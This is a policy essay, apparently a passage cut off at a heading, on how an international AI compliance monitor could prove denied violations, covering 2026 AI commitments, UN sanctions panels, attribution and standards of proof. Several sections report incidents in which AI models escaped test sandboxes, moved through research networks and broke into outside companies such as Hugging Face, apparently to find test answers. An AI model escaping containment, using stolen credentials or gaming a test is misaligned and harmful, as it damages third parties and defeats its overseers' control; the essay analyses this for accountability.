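# Evidentiary standards for an international AI compliance monitor: how a denied violation could be established

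## What an AI monitor would have to establish and how it could be denied

An international AI compliance monitor would check whether states and companies keep their commitments about artificial intelligence. No such body exists as of December 2026, though several governments want one. Like sanctions and arms-control investigators, it would often face denials from the party that broke a commitment. It would then have to show other governments what happened, when they did not see it themselves and some would prefer not to know.

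### Commitments a monitor could check

Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. A developer makes such a model in a training run, a very large computation measured by its total number of arithmetic operations. A treaty could cap that number, or require developers to give notice before they exceed a set level. To check such a rule, a monitor would have to learn how much computing a particular set of chips did and what it was for.

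Governments and companies have already signed other kinds of commitments. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits developers of frontier models to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, and build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The declaration sets no cap on training runs and no shared limit on risk.

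The wording is vague in places where a monitor would need it to be precise. Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a government had failed to recognise that value.

Even with better wording, some commitments are much easier to check than others. If a company has promised to publish a safety plan, anyone can look for the plan, but it is harder to check whether staff follow it. A test before release leaves records with whoever ran it. Incident reporting is hard to check because an empty register could mean either that nothing went wrong or that incidents went unreported.

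### Who has which powers in late 2026

The clearest demand for a monitor came from Norway and Finland. On 21 September 2026 their leaders, together with leaders or ministers of eighteen other countries and the President of the European Commission, jointly issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

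*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the large AI powers missing a day later: the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India. By 25 September the number of countries had risen to 26, according to Perspektif's Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), but the US and China, the two states that matter most to the proposal, were still absent. The call is a request to explore an idea and gives nobody any power.

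China has backed an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). WAICO's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that the agreement provides for only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council takes decisions and the Secretariat carries them out (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*), but neither is an inspectorate.

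The American arrangement operates through the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and a committee of the company's board that receives all the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves".

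The companies later agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment to have boards review compliance is even weaker. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

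An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the US government spend up to a month vetting the most advanced models for national security risks before release. Newsday reported that developers take part voluntarily. In September ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, sent Trump a coalition letter urging the administration to publish the framework behind the order. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders who want to show that a company fell short cannot compare its conduct with the standard.

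Only the European Commission has a law to enforce. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models (models with many possible uses, such as those behind chatbots), evaluate the models itself, restrict or recall them, and fine the makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times finding that the AI safety unit of the Commission's AI Office has only about 40 people. The Times also found that when OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

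The Commission can compel evidence from companies that offer models in the EU and act against them, but it has no authority over a foreign government that trains a model for its own use. Company boards can question the auditors their companies hired, and WAICO's Council can make decisions for its members. None of these bodies can investigate a state that denies breaking an international commitment on AI.

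### The UN panel of experts

The closest existing model is how the UN monitors sanctions. When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions such as an arms embargo, it usually sets up a committee of all fifteen Council members to run them. The Council can also appoint a small group of specialists, often called a "panel of experts", to find out who is breaking the sanctions and report to the committee. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, counted nine such groups in June 2024, which served ten of the fourteen committees then active.

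Panels exist because the committees could not do this work from New York. In 1995 the Council set up a commission to investigate breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda. In 1999 Robert Fowler, a former chair of the Angola sanctions committee, saw that nobody was enforcing the sanctions on the rebel group UNITA, and recommended that experts trace its arms, oil, diamonds and money. The Angola panel reported in March 2000 and named many violators, from private companies to sitting heads of state. Later panels copied its approach.

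A panel is designed to be independent, so its members serve in a personal capacity and the UN hires them as consultants instead of staff. Some critics say the experts still depend on the UN for support, which may weaken that independence. A panel cannot convict anyone, and it has no subpoena power, so it cannot force a witness to talk or a bank to share its records. Its members travel, write to governments, search databases and interview the people they suspect. Governments cooperate unevenly and sometimes interfere. Kapoor found that panels' working methods, including their standards of evidence, were ad hoc, although a Council working group published recommended standards in 2006.

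The panel then reports to states, some of which may be allies of the accused. This would be almost unavoidable for AI. The United States and China both hold permanent seats on the Security Council, so if a monitor reported to the same kind of committee, the members receiving a case against a leading American or Chinese laboratory would include the laboratory's own government.

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have treaty rights to enter certain sites, and an AI monitor might one day have such rights too. But neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration gives international inspectors a right to enter a data centre. Without one, a monitor would have to work much as the panels do, relying on what people choose to show it and what it can observe from outside. It would be worse off than the panels in one respect, because Council sanctions bind every UN member, whereas most of the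 AI commitments of 2026 are voluntary.

### Allegations and findings

Suppose an intelligence service tells the monitor that a laboratory in a rival country released a model without running the tests it had promised. This claim is an allegation, however detailed the file is, and becomes a finding only when the monitor states in its own name that the laboratory skipped the tests. If the monitor writes only that it "received information" about skipped tests, it has passed on the allegation, though a hurried reader may well mistake the sentence for a finding.

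The monitor could make findings of fact alone, or it could also conclude that those facts amount to a broken commitment. It may be able to do only the first.

Mascellino reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed during 2026 that some of their models had gone beyond their test environments. Nobody therefore had to prove the basic fact over the companies' denials. Proof is harder when the company or state denies what happened.

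### Five forms of denial

There are roughly five ways to say no, and they call for different evidence in reply.

The simplest denial is that the violation did not happen. For example, a monitor might learn from electricity bills that a large data centre ran at full load all spring, and conclude that the operator trained a model there without giving notice. The operator could reply that it trained nothing and used the chips to answer customers' questions. The monitor could not settle this from monthly bills, since both kinds of work can use the same chips and the same power.

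The accused may instead accept that the event happened but deny responsibility for it. For example, a government might accept that someone trained a prohibited model on its territory but blame a foreign client who rented the computers through a shell company. The dispute is then about attribution, meaning which state, firm or person is responsible, and more proof that the training run took place does not help resolve it.

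A company may also admit that an event happened and that it was involved, but deny that the event was a breach. For example, a company that promised to test its models before release might let its staff use an untested model for six months, and its lawyers might argue that an internal tool has not been released. The dispute would then be about what "release" means, since both sides agree on the facts. That definition can matter a lot, as it does for the exemption for pre-release testing in the EU's AI Act.

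A company can also claim that the evidence is fake. Suppose a former employee gives the monitor the log of a training run, a file that records when the run began and how many chips it used, and the company says she wrote it herself. This is possible, because a log is usually plain text and a language model can produce a convincing one in seconds. The monitor therefore needs some way to show where the file came from and that nobody has altered it since.

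Finally, the accused can ignore the evidence and say that the investigators are biased. A Chinese laboratory might point out that two of the monitor's experts used to work for its American competitor. Uuk notes that Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", so an American laboratory could say that the investigators began from a premise its own president rejects. The politics of 2026 make this denial easy. The September signatories could found a monitor without Washington or Beijing, and both could then dismiss it as a body that represents other countries. A monitor based at WAICO in Shanghai would invite the same complaint from Washington.

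The accused can use more than one of these denials. A government can announce that there was no training run and then, when photographs of the site appear, say that a tenant was responsible and that the run was too small to count anyway. These statements contradict one another, but each new one makes the monitor investigate a different question. It is therefore safer for the monitor to have an answer to all five denials before it publishes.

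Any of the five denials may be true. Data centres do rent computers to strangers, leaked documents are sometimes forgeries, and investigators have prejudices. A monitor that treats each denial as further evidence of guilt cannot discover that it got the case wrong.

### What it means to withstand denial

A finding withstands denial if undecided states can test it and accept it afterward. The accused does not have to agree, because otherwise any violator could void a finding by refusing to accept it. Convincing the accuser's allies is not enough, since they probably believed the allegation before anyone investigated it.

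Kazakhstan is a good example of a government the monitor would need to convince. Its president signed the Norwegian and Finnish call in September 2026, two months after the country became a founding member of WAICO. A government with ties to both camps has good reason to ask how the monitor reached its findings.

To test a finding, an undecided government has to see enough of the evidence to judge its strength, and it has to know why the monitor rejected the accused's explanation. Ideally, its own specialists could also repeat a measurement or question the company. Giving governments this access is most of the difficulty, because the best evidence may be a witness whose name the monitor must protect or a record full of trade secrets. If the monitor withholds too much, undecided governments have little to rely on except its reputation. Publishing everything could expose the witness and would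 give the accused more material to attack. The monitor should accept the risk of attack, because a finding that can't withstand close scrutiny should be rejected.

A state can accept a report's findings and still not act on them, for example because the accused is too useful an ally to offend. Kapoor lists unimplemented recommendations among the panels' standing problems.

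## What counts as a breach and who answers for it

A finding that someone broke a commitment has three parts: a rule, an act, and a party responsible for the act. Logs, photographs and witnesses are mostly evidence of the act. An accused company can accept that evidence and still dispute the rule or its responsibility. AI companies and their critics argued over both in 2026.

### OpenAI and the missing risk tiers

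The best-documented argument about a rule concerns *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), which requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks and then to comply with it. The developer decides what goes into the framework. If it breaks the framework, it can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case.

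In February 2026, six weeks after California's AI safety law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high". The group said that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for any model with that rating, to stop it from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not applied them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Attorney General's office would neither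 confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project made a second claim in September, and outsiders can check much more of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes the accusation that OpenAI published a new framework in May that sorts risks into tiers, then released three models without assigning a tier to any of them. The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September.

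Whether this is a breach depends on what OpenAI promised. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets out three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI writes that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" and that it publishes "details of these assessments" at a model's launch, either in a system card (the safety report released with a model) or elsewhere. The framework contains no explicit promise to publish the tier.

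The simplest version of the charge, that OpenAI published no tiers, is weaker than it sounds because a lawyer for the company could argue that "details" need not include a number.

The charge about loss of control is stronger. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, and their results, no later than a model's release. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and causing mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. If it did this for Astra, a summary should be public; otherwise, it did not follow its framework. According to Forlini, the system cards have no section with such a summary.

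OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called an older document, the Preparedness Framework, the "foundation" of its approach, and described the new framework as an explanation of how its practices line up with the law. OpenAI did publish test results under the older document, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. This is a reasonable answer for cyber risk, because "critical" means roughly the same as the new framework's third tier. It doesn't work for loss of control, because the older document has no such category, as the Midas Project points out. OpenAI could argue that its tests for self-improvement partly cover loss of control, and also that its loss-of-control tiers are mostly exploratory. But OpenAI itself wrote that the new framework "is our Frontier AI Framework" under California law, which makes it hard to treat the document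 as just a guide to the older one.

SB 53 protects statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That would help OpenAI if the state accused it of lying when it said it was "confident", but it would not excuse a missing summary. The state would also have to show that each model is legally a frontier model, meaning that its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which an outsider usually cannot measure.

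No regulator appears to have ruled on the missing tiers. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena on 30 September, but that investigation concerned the July hack of Hugging Face. The state sued OpenAI in November. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, though the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

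A monitor in the state's position could safely name the three models and publish the fact that their system cards give no tiers. It could not say that OpenAI skipped the assessments, because the evidence above doesn't show what OpenAI assessed in private. It could say that the public summary on loss of control is missing, and that this looks like a breach unless OpenAI can point to the page where it appears.

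### The EU's research exemption

In Europe the dispute is about how far the AI Act's exemption for testing before release extends, and therefore whether the rule applies at all. Days after OpenAI disclosed the hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Neither company disputes the facts.

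Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act inside a test, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and Hugging Face has customers in the EU. 黃 (2026) reports both positions in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*.

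The text of the Act partly supports both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions", but this is a weak answer to Scannell because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these models to get out. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's requirement that makers of the riskiest general-purpose models assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that these duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product law and its main concepts concern products that reach a market.

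Release dates could help settle whether an exemption for models not yet on the market would apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes OpenAI as saying the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, after a preview in June. If European customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol when the attack began, the exemption would fit that model poorly.

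The Commission may choose to investigate a different act. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to prove that a company assessed the risks badly before the test, and the evidence for that is in the company's files, not on Hugging Face's servers.

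By late November both companies had answered two rounds of questions about how many incidents there were, how many affected the EU, and how they had changed their risk assessments. Formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission has not found either company in breach.

### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

Better drafting would have prevented much of this arguing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn goals for AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims". In an example from a War on the Rocks article, the United States and China agree to ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on certain chips, unless the state declares it in advance and allows monitoring. To find a breach, the monitor would need to show that a run took place, exceeded the limit and had not been declared.

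The Paris Declaration's promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" is nothing like this. A company could turn away every evaluator and say that none was appropriate. Here is how a checkable version might read, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

> For each model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, the developer gives two evaluators from the monitor's list full access for at least 20 working days. Access ends at least 10 days before anyone outside the company, or more than 50 people inside it, can use the model. Within five days after access ends, the developer files the access log and both evaluators' unedited reports with the monitor.

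| Element | Paris Declaration | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "support" evaluation | two evaluators, 20 working days |
| Threshold | "where appropriate" | more than 10^26 operations |
| Date | none | 10 days before wider use |
| Required record | none | access log and both reports, within five days |

The required record matters most because, without it, the monitor would have to prove that no evaluation took place, which is hard. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, lists this asymmetric burden of proof among the main challenges for AI agreements. When a record is required, the monitor only has to show that no file arrived by the deadline. The developer can still argue about why the file is missing, but it can no longer defend itself by saying that the evaluation happened where the monitor couldn't see it.

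The count of 50 people inside the company deals with the argument that an internal tool has not been "released". A company could still make that argument about SB 53's release-day reports, because the law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party.

Precision has drawbacks. A developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations, even if the model is dangerous. It could also understate the total, so a threshold is useful only if someone else can measure the total. California's legislators seem to have recognized this, since they told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the law's definitions, whether parties other than the developer can verify them. Governments and companies may also sign a vague text because it is vague. Some of the companies behind the Paris Declaration would probably not sign the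 version above.

A precise rule can also fail to cover a serious incident. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face attack caused none of these. One branch of the definition doesn't require such harm, but it applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading may be too generous to OpenAI, since the company designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, but the state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI.

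OpenAI has since proposed that developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording would cover what happened to Hugging Face.

A monitor will often have to work with vague promises that others wrote, so it should publish its reading of the disputed words before it investigates anyone. If it has not, it can report the facts and state the breach conditionally, for example that the company broke its promise on a given date if "release" includes use by staff. Undecided governments can then accept the facts without taking a side on the definition.

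### When a state answers for an act

Once the rule is clear, the monitor has to say who was responsible. For states, lawyers usually start from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under them, a state answers for its organs, such as ministries, the army and the police, even when an official exceeds instructions. It generally does not answer for private people or companies unless they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

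That exception is narrow. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that this support was not enough to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

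Suppose a private laboratory exceeds an international cap on training runs, using chips its government paid for and electricity its government subsidised. Under the 1986 test, the money would not make the run an act of the state. The monitor would need something like a ministry order for that run, which it would be unlikely to get.

States can also be responsible for what they fail to stop. In 2007 the same court ruled on the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosnian Muslims. It held that Serbia had not committed the genocide, because those forces were neither organs of the Serbian state nor under its effective control. But it found that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide, because it had strong influence over the forces, knew there was a serious risk, and did not show that it had tried to stop them.

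Companies raise a smaller version of the same problem, because a company is often several legal persons. In its framework, OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. California sued two other OpenAI entities, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. A commitment should name the legal entity that answers for it, because otherwise the parties may spend the first year of any case establishing which one does.

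### Iran and the Yemen panel

In January 2018 the UN's panel of experts on Yemen relied on a duty to prevent arms supplies when it could not show who had sent the weapons. The Security Council had imposed an arms embargo on the Houthi movement and its allies in 2015, ordering every state to take the necessary measures to prevent the direct or indirect supply of arms to them from its territory or by its nationals. The panel examined the remains of ballistic missiles that the Houthis fired at Saudi Arabia in 2017.

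The panel concluded that the missiles and some military drones were of Iranian origin and had entered Yemen after the embargo began. Iran denied supplying them. The panel found that Iran had not complied with the embargo because it had failed to take the necessary measures to prevent the supply. The panel did not need to say whether a general, a state company or a smuggler had sent the missiles, or whether anyone in Tehran had approved the shipment.

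The Security Council did not endorse the finding. On 26 February 2018 Britain proposed a resolution that would have renewed the Yemen sanctions and expressed concern about Iran's non-compliance. Eleven members voted for it, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, which permanent members have also used to protect allies in other sanctions disputes. The Russian ambassador called the conclusions about Iran uncorroborated. The Council then unanimously passed a Russian text that renewed the sanctions and the panel without mentioning Iran.

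### When a model acts without instructions

Unlike a missile exporter, an AI company can say that its product committed the breach. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and, by its own account, had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

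OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company. Anthropic said in its September 2026 assessment, which by then covered four cases, that it had told its models they were in a simulation when a misconfiguration had in fact connected them to the internet. Google reported a third kind of incident the same month. Soares writes that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies after guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test.

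Each company was still responsible for its models, because it ran them on a test it had designed. A state answers for a soldier who exceeds orders, and there is no obvious reason to be more lenient with a company whose software exceeds its instructions. A company that says "We did not tell it to" is making a claim about its intent. Intent matters if the rule forbids deliberate hacking, but much less if the rule requires a company to keep its models contained.

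California has taken the second approach. In the complaint, the Attorney General dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

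### Does a duty to prevent remove the need for attribution?

The Yemen finding and the California suit suggest a shortcut. If the monitor can show that the accused failed to prevent something, perhaps it never has to show who did it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The accused had a duty to prevent this kind of event.
2. The event came from territory, people or machines under its control.
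3. It knew or should have known about the risk, and could have acted.
4. It did not take the measures that the duty required.

If all four premises are true, the accused is in breach, no matter who gave the order. The argument is valid, so anyone who objects has to dispute at least one of them.

Iran plainly had a duty to prevent, because the Security Council wrote one into a binding resolution. Few AI commitments contain a similar duty. The Paris Declaration's signatories promise mechanisms that can shut a model down, but not that no model will escape. A monitor could appeal to general international law, under which a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. The International Court of Justice applied that principle to Albania in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. But governments disagree about how far the principle binds them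 in cyberspace, so the accused could easily dispute a finding that depends on it.

The premise about control still requires some attribution. Investigators can identify a missile found in Yemen as Iranian-made without knowing who shipped it, since a buyer in a third country could have passed it on. That is unlikely with ballistic missiles, because very few people have any to resell, but quite likely with AI models, which are files that anyone can copy. Many Chinese developers publish their models, so identifying the model behind an attack may not show who ran it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. If it had denied the connection, investigators would have needed technical records of what the models did and where they ran.

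OpenAI would struggle to claim that it could not have known. Its models had already escaped a test in May and reached RubyGems, a software package repository. Soares reports that OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act required about this escape. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored further signs in the weeks before the July attack. OpenAI has also told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although that figure does not show how many cases came before July. Anthropic could claim more plausibly that it believed its test was offline. Still, checking whether a machine can reach the internet takes a few seconds, and it is reasonable to expect a company to check before it tells a model to attack things.

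A state may have a better excuse if a foreign client rents a data centre through a shell company, because the host government may not know what the chips are being used for. A duty to prevent an unreported training run is fair only if the government also has the power to ask how the chips are being used.

The hardest premise to prove is that the accused did too little. A duty to prevent normally requires only reasonable care, and a burglary does not prove that the owner left the door unlocked. If the monitor infers the failure from the event alone, it treats a duty of care as a guarantee. The Yemen panel came close to doing this when it inferred that Iran had failed to prevent the supply of missiles from good evidence that they were Iranian and arrived after the embargo began. I think the inference was sound for ballistic missiles, which states guard closely and do not lose through careless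 customs work. It would be weaker for a model that escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

OpenAI says that it has since strengthened the isolation of its research systems, expanded the monitoring of models in training and testing, and written clearer rules for when staff should escalate a concern. These reforms show that such measures were possible, but not that OpenAI was careless to lack them in July. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from making them. The spokesperson's point about other laboratories also matters, because if every developer's tests leak, OpenAI may have met the standard of its industry. The monitor could answer that the whole industry's standard is too low, but it would need a written rule to support that finding.

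One objection to the conclusion is that failing to prevent a transfer is a lesser charge than carrying it out, so the panel's finding understated what happened if Iran's government sent the missiles on purpose. The milder wording also did not persuade Russia, though it may have made it easier for a government like Kazakhstan's to abstain.

Under a duty to prevent, the monitor doesn't have to prove who gave the order, which is often the question it has least hope of answering. It still has to connect the event to something the accused controlled and show which precaution was missing. Identifying the missing precaution is much easier if the commitment lists the precautions required. For tests of hacking ability, a rule could require the developer to run a connection check before each test and keep the result, to have a person on call who can stop the test, and to report any contact with an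 outside system within 72 hours. A company whose model escaped despite these precautions could then be cleared by showing its records. Failure to report needs its own penalty, because otherwise only the companies that disclose their accidents will be held responsible for them.

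## How certain a finding must be

Even with a precise rule and a known suspect, a monitor will rarely be certain that a breach took place. It therefore needs a standard of proof, which sets how certain it must be before it states a finding. The burden of proof determines who has to prove the claim. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* explains that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) must reject a claim if the accusing state brings no good evidence, but does not have to accept the claim if the accused state brings none. A monitor would also carry the burden of proof whenever it accused anyone.

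### Five standards of proof

Lawyers commonly use five named levels of certainty. The lowest is reasonable grounds to suspect, which requires specific facts that would make a sensible person think a breach may have occurred. Police in England and Wales must meet this standard to arrest someone without a warrant. They later release many of those people without charge, so a suspicion that meets the standard can easily be wrong.

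The next standard is reasonable grounds to believe, which is met when a sensible person would conclude from the evidence that the breach occurred, even if other explanations remain possible. The OPCW (2026), the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, describes this standard as "a sufficient and reliable body of information". Its investigators used it in January 2026 to conclude that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, and the OPCW (2023) had used it earlier for the attack on Douma.

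The balance of probabilities requires a claim to be more likely than not, that is, more than 50% likely. Civil courts in England use it for most disputes, such as whether a builder broke a contract. American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence.

Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on claims from the two countries' war of 1998 to 2000, required such evidence before holding either state liable for mistreating prisoners of war.

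The highest of the five standards is proof beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves no other sensible explanation of the evidence. The International Criminal Court requires it for a conviction.

Anti-doping cases in sport use a standard of proof between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, New Zealand's version of the world anti-doping rules, the commission must prove a violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel, which must consider how serious the allegation is. The Court of Arbitration for Sport applies the same test on appeal.

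Anti-doping rules require less proof from the athlete than from the anti-doping authority. If an accredited laboratory finds a banned substance, the rules presume that it handled the sample properly. The athlete can overturn that presumption by showing, on a balance of probability, that the laboratory departed from its standards in a way that could reasonably have caused the result. The authority must then prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, which is a higher standard, that the departure did not cause the result. An AI monitor could adopt the same arrangement. A company that disputed a measurement of its computing would only have to show a fault that could explain the reading, and the monitor would then have to prove that the fault did not cause it.

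A standard of proof is a minimum, and the evidence can go far beyond it. For Kafr Zeita, the OPCW's investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, and examined whether someone could have staged the scene. A reader who sees only the phrase "reasonable grounds" could easily think the case was weaker than it was.

### The ICJ and the gravest charges

The ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. It applied this standard in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* on 19 November 2026, when it decided by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. According to the international lawyer Marko Milanovic (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the Court reaffirmed that more serious allegations require greater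 certainty. He thinks that "fully conclusive" in practice means beyond reasonable doubt, and that the Court avoids the second phrase because it belongs to criminal trials.

The case also shows how a court may treat a report based on a lower standard. A UN fact-finding mission had concluded, on reasonable grounds, that the army's campaign included genocidal acts. Myanmar's lawyers told the Court that the mission was biased and its conclusions fell short of the proof needed for genocide, according to The Financial Express' *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide*. The Court agreed that the lower standard called for some caution but found the mission's methods rigorous and its reports credible. It gave considerable weight to a second UN body, which had collected evidence aimed at proof beyond reasonable doubt. A monitor that expects courts or governments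 to use its work later should therefore collect evidence to a higher standard than its own report requires.

A very high standard also means that many true accusations fail. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued before the judgment that the International Court of Justice's rules of evidence were "structurally designed" to make findings of genocide rare. Martin's *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (2026) points out that in the Court's earlier cases, the evidence of genocide in Bosnia met the standard only for Srebrenica, and the evidence of genocide in Croatia did not meet it at all.

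The Myanmar judgment shows that the standard can be met, but the judges disagreed about whether it was. Without a written plan to commit genocide, the Court infers intent from what the army did, and only if genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the six dissenters thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation too. They also accused the majority of keeping the old standard in name while relaxing it in practice. In the first part of his article, Milanovic finds some truth in this but considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole.

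Fifteen judges heard the same evidence, applied the same "fully conclusive" standard and split nine to six. If each had also stated their certainty as a number, outsiders could at least tell whether the judges disagreed about the evidence or about how much certainty the standard requires.

### UN panels set their own standards

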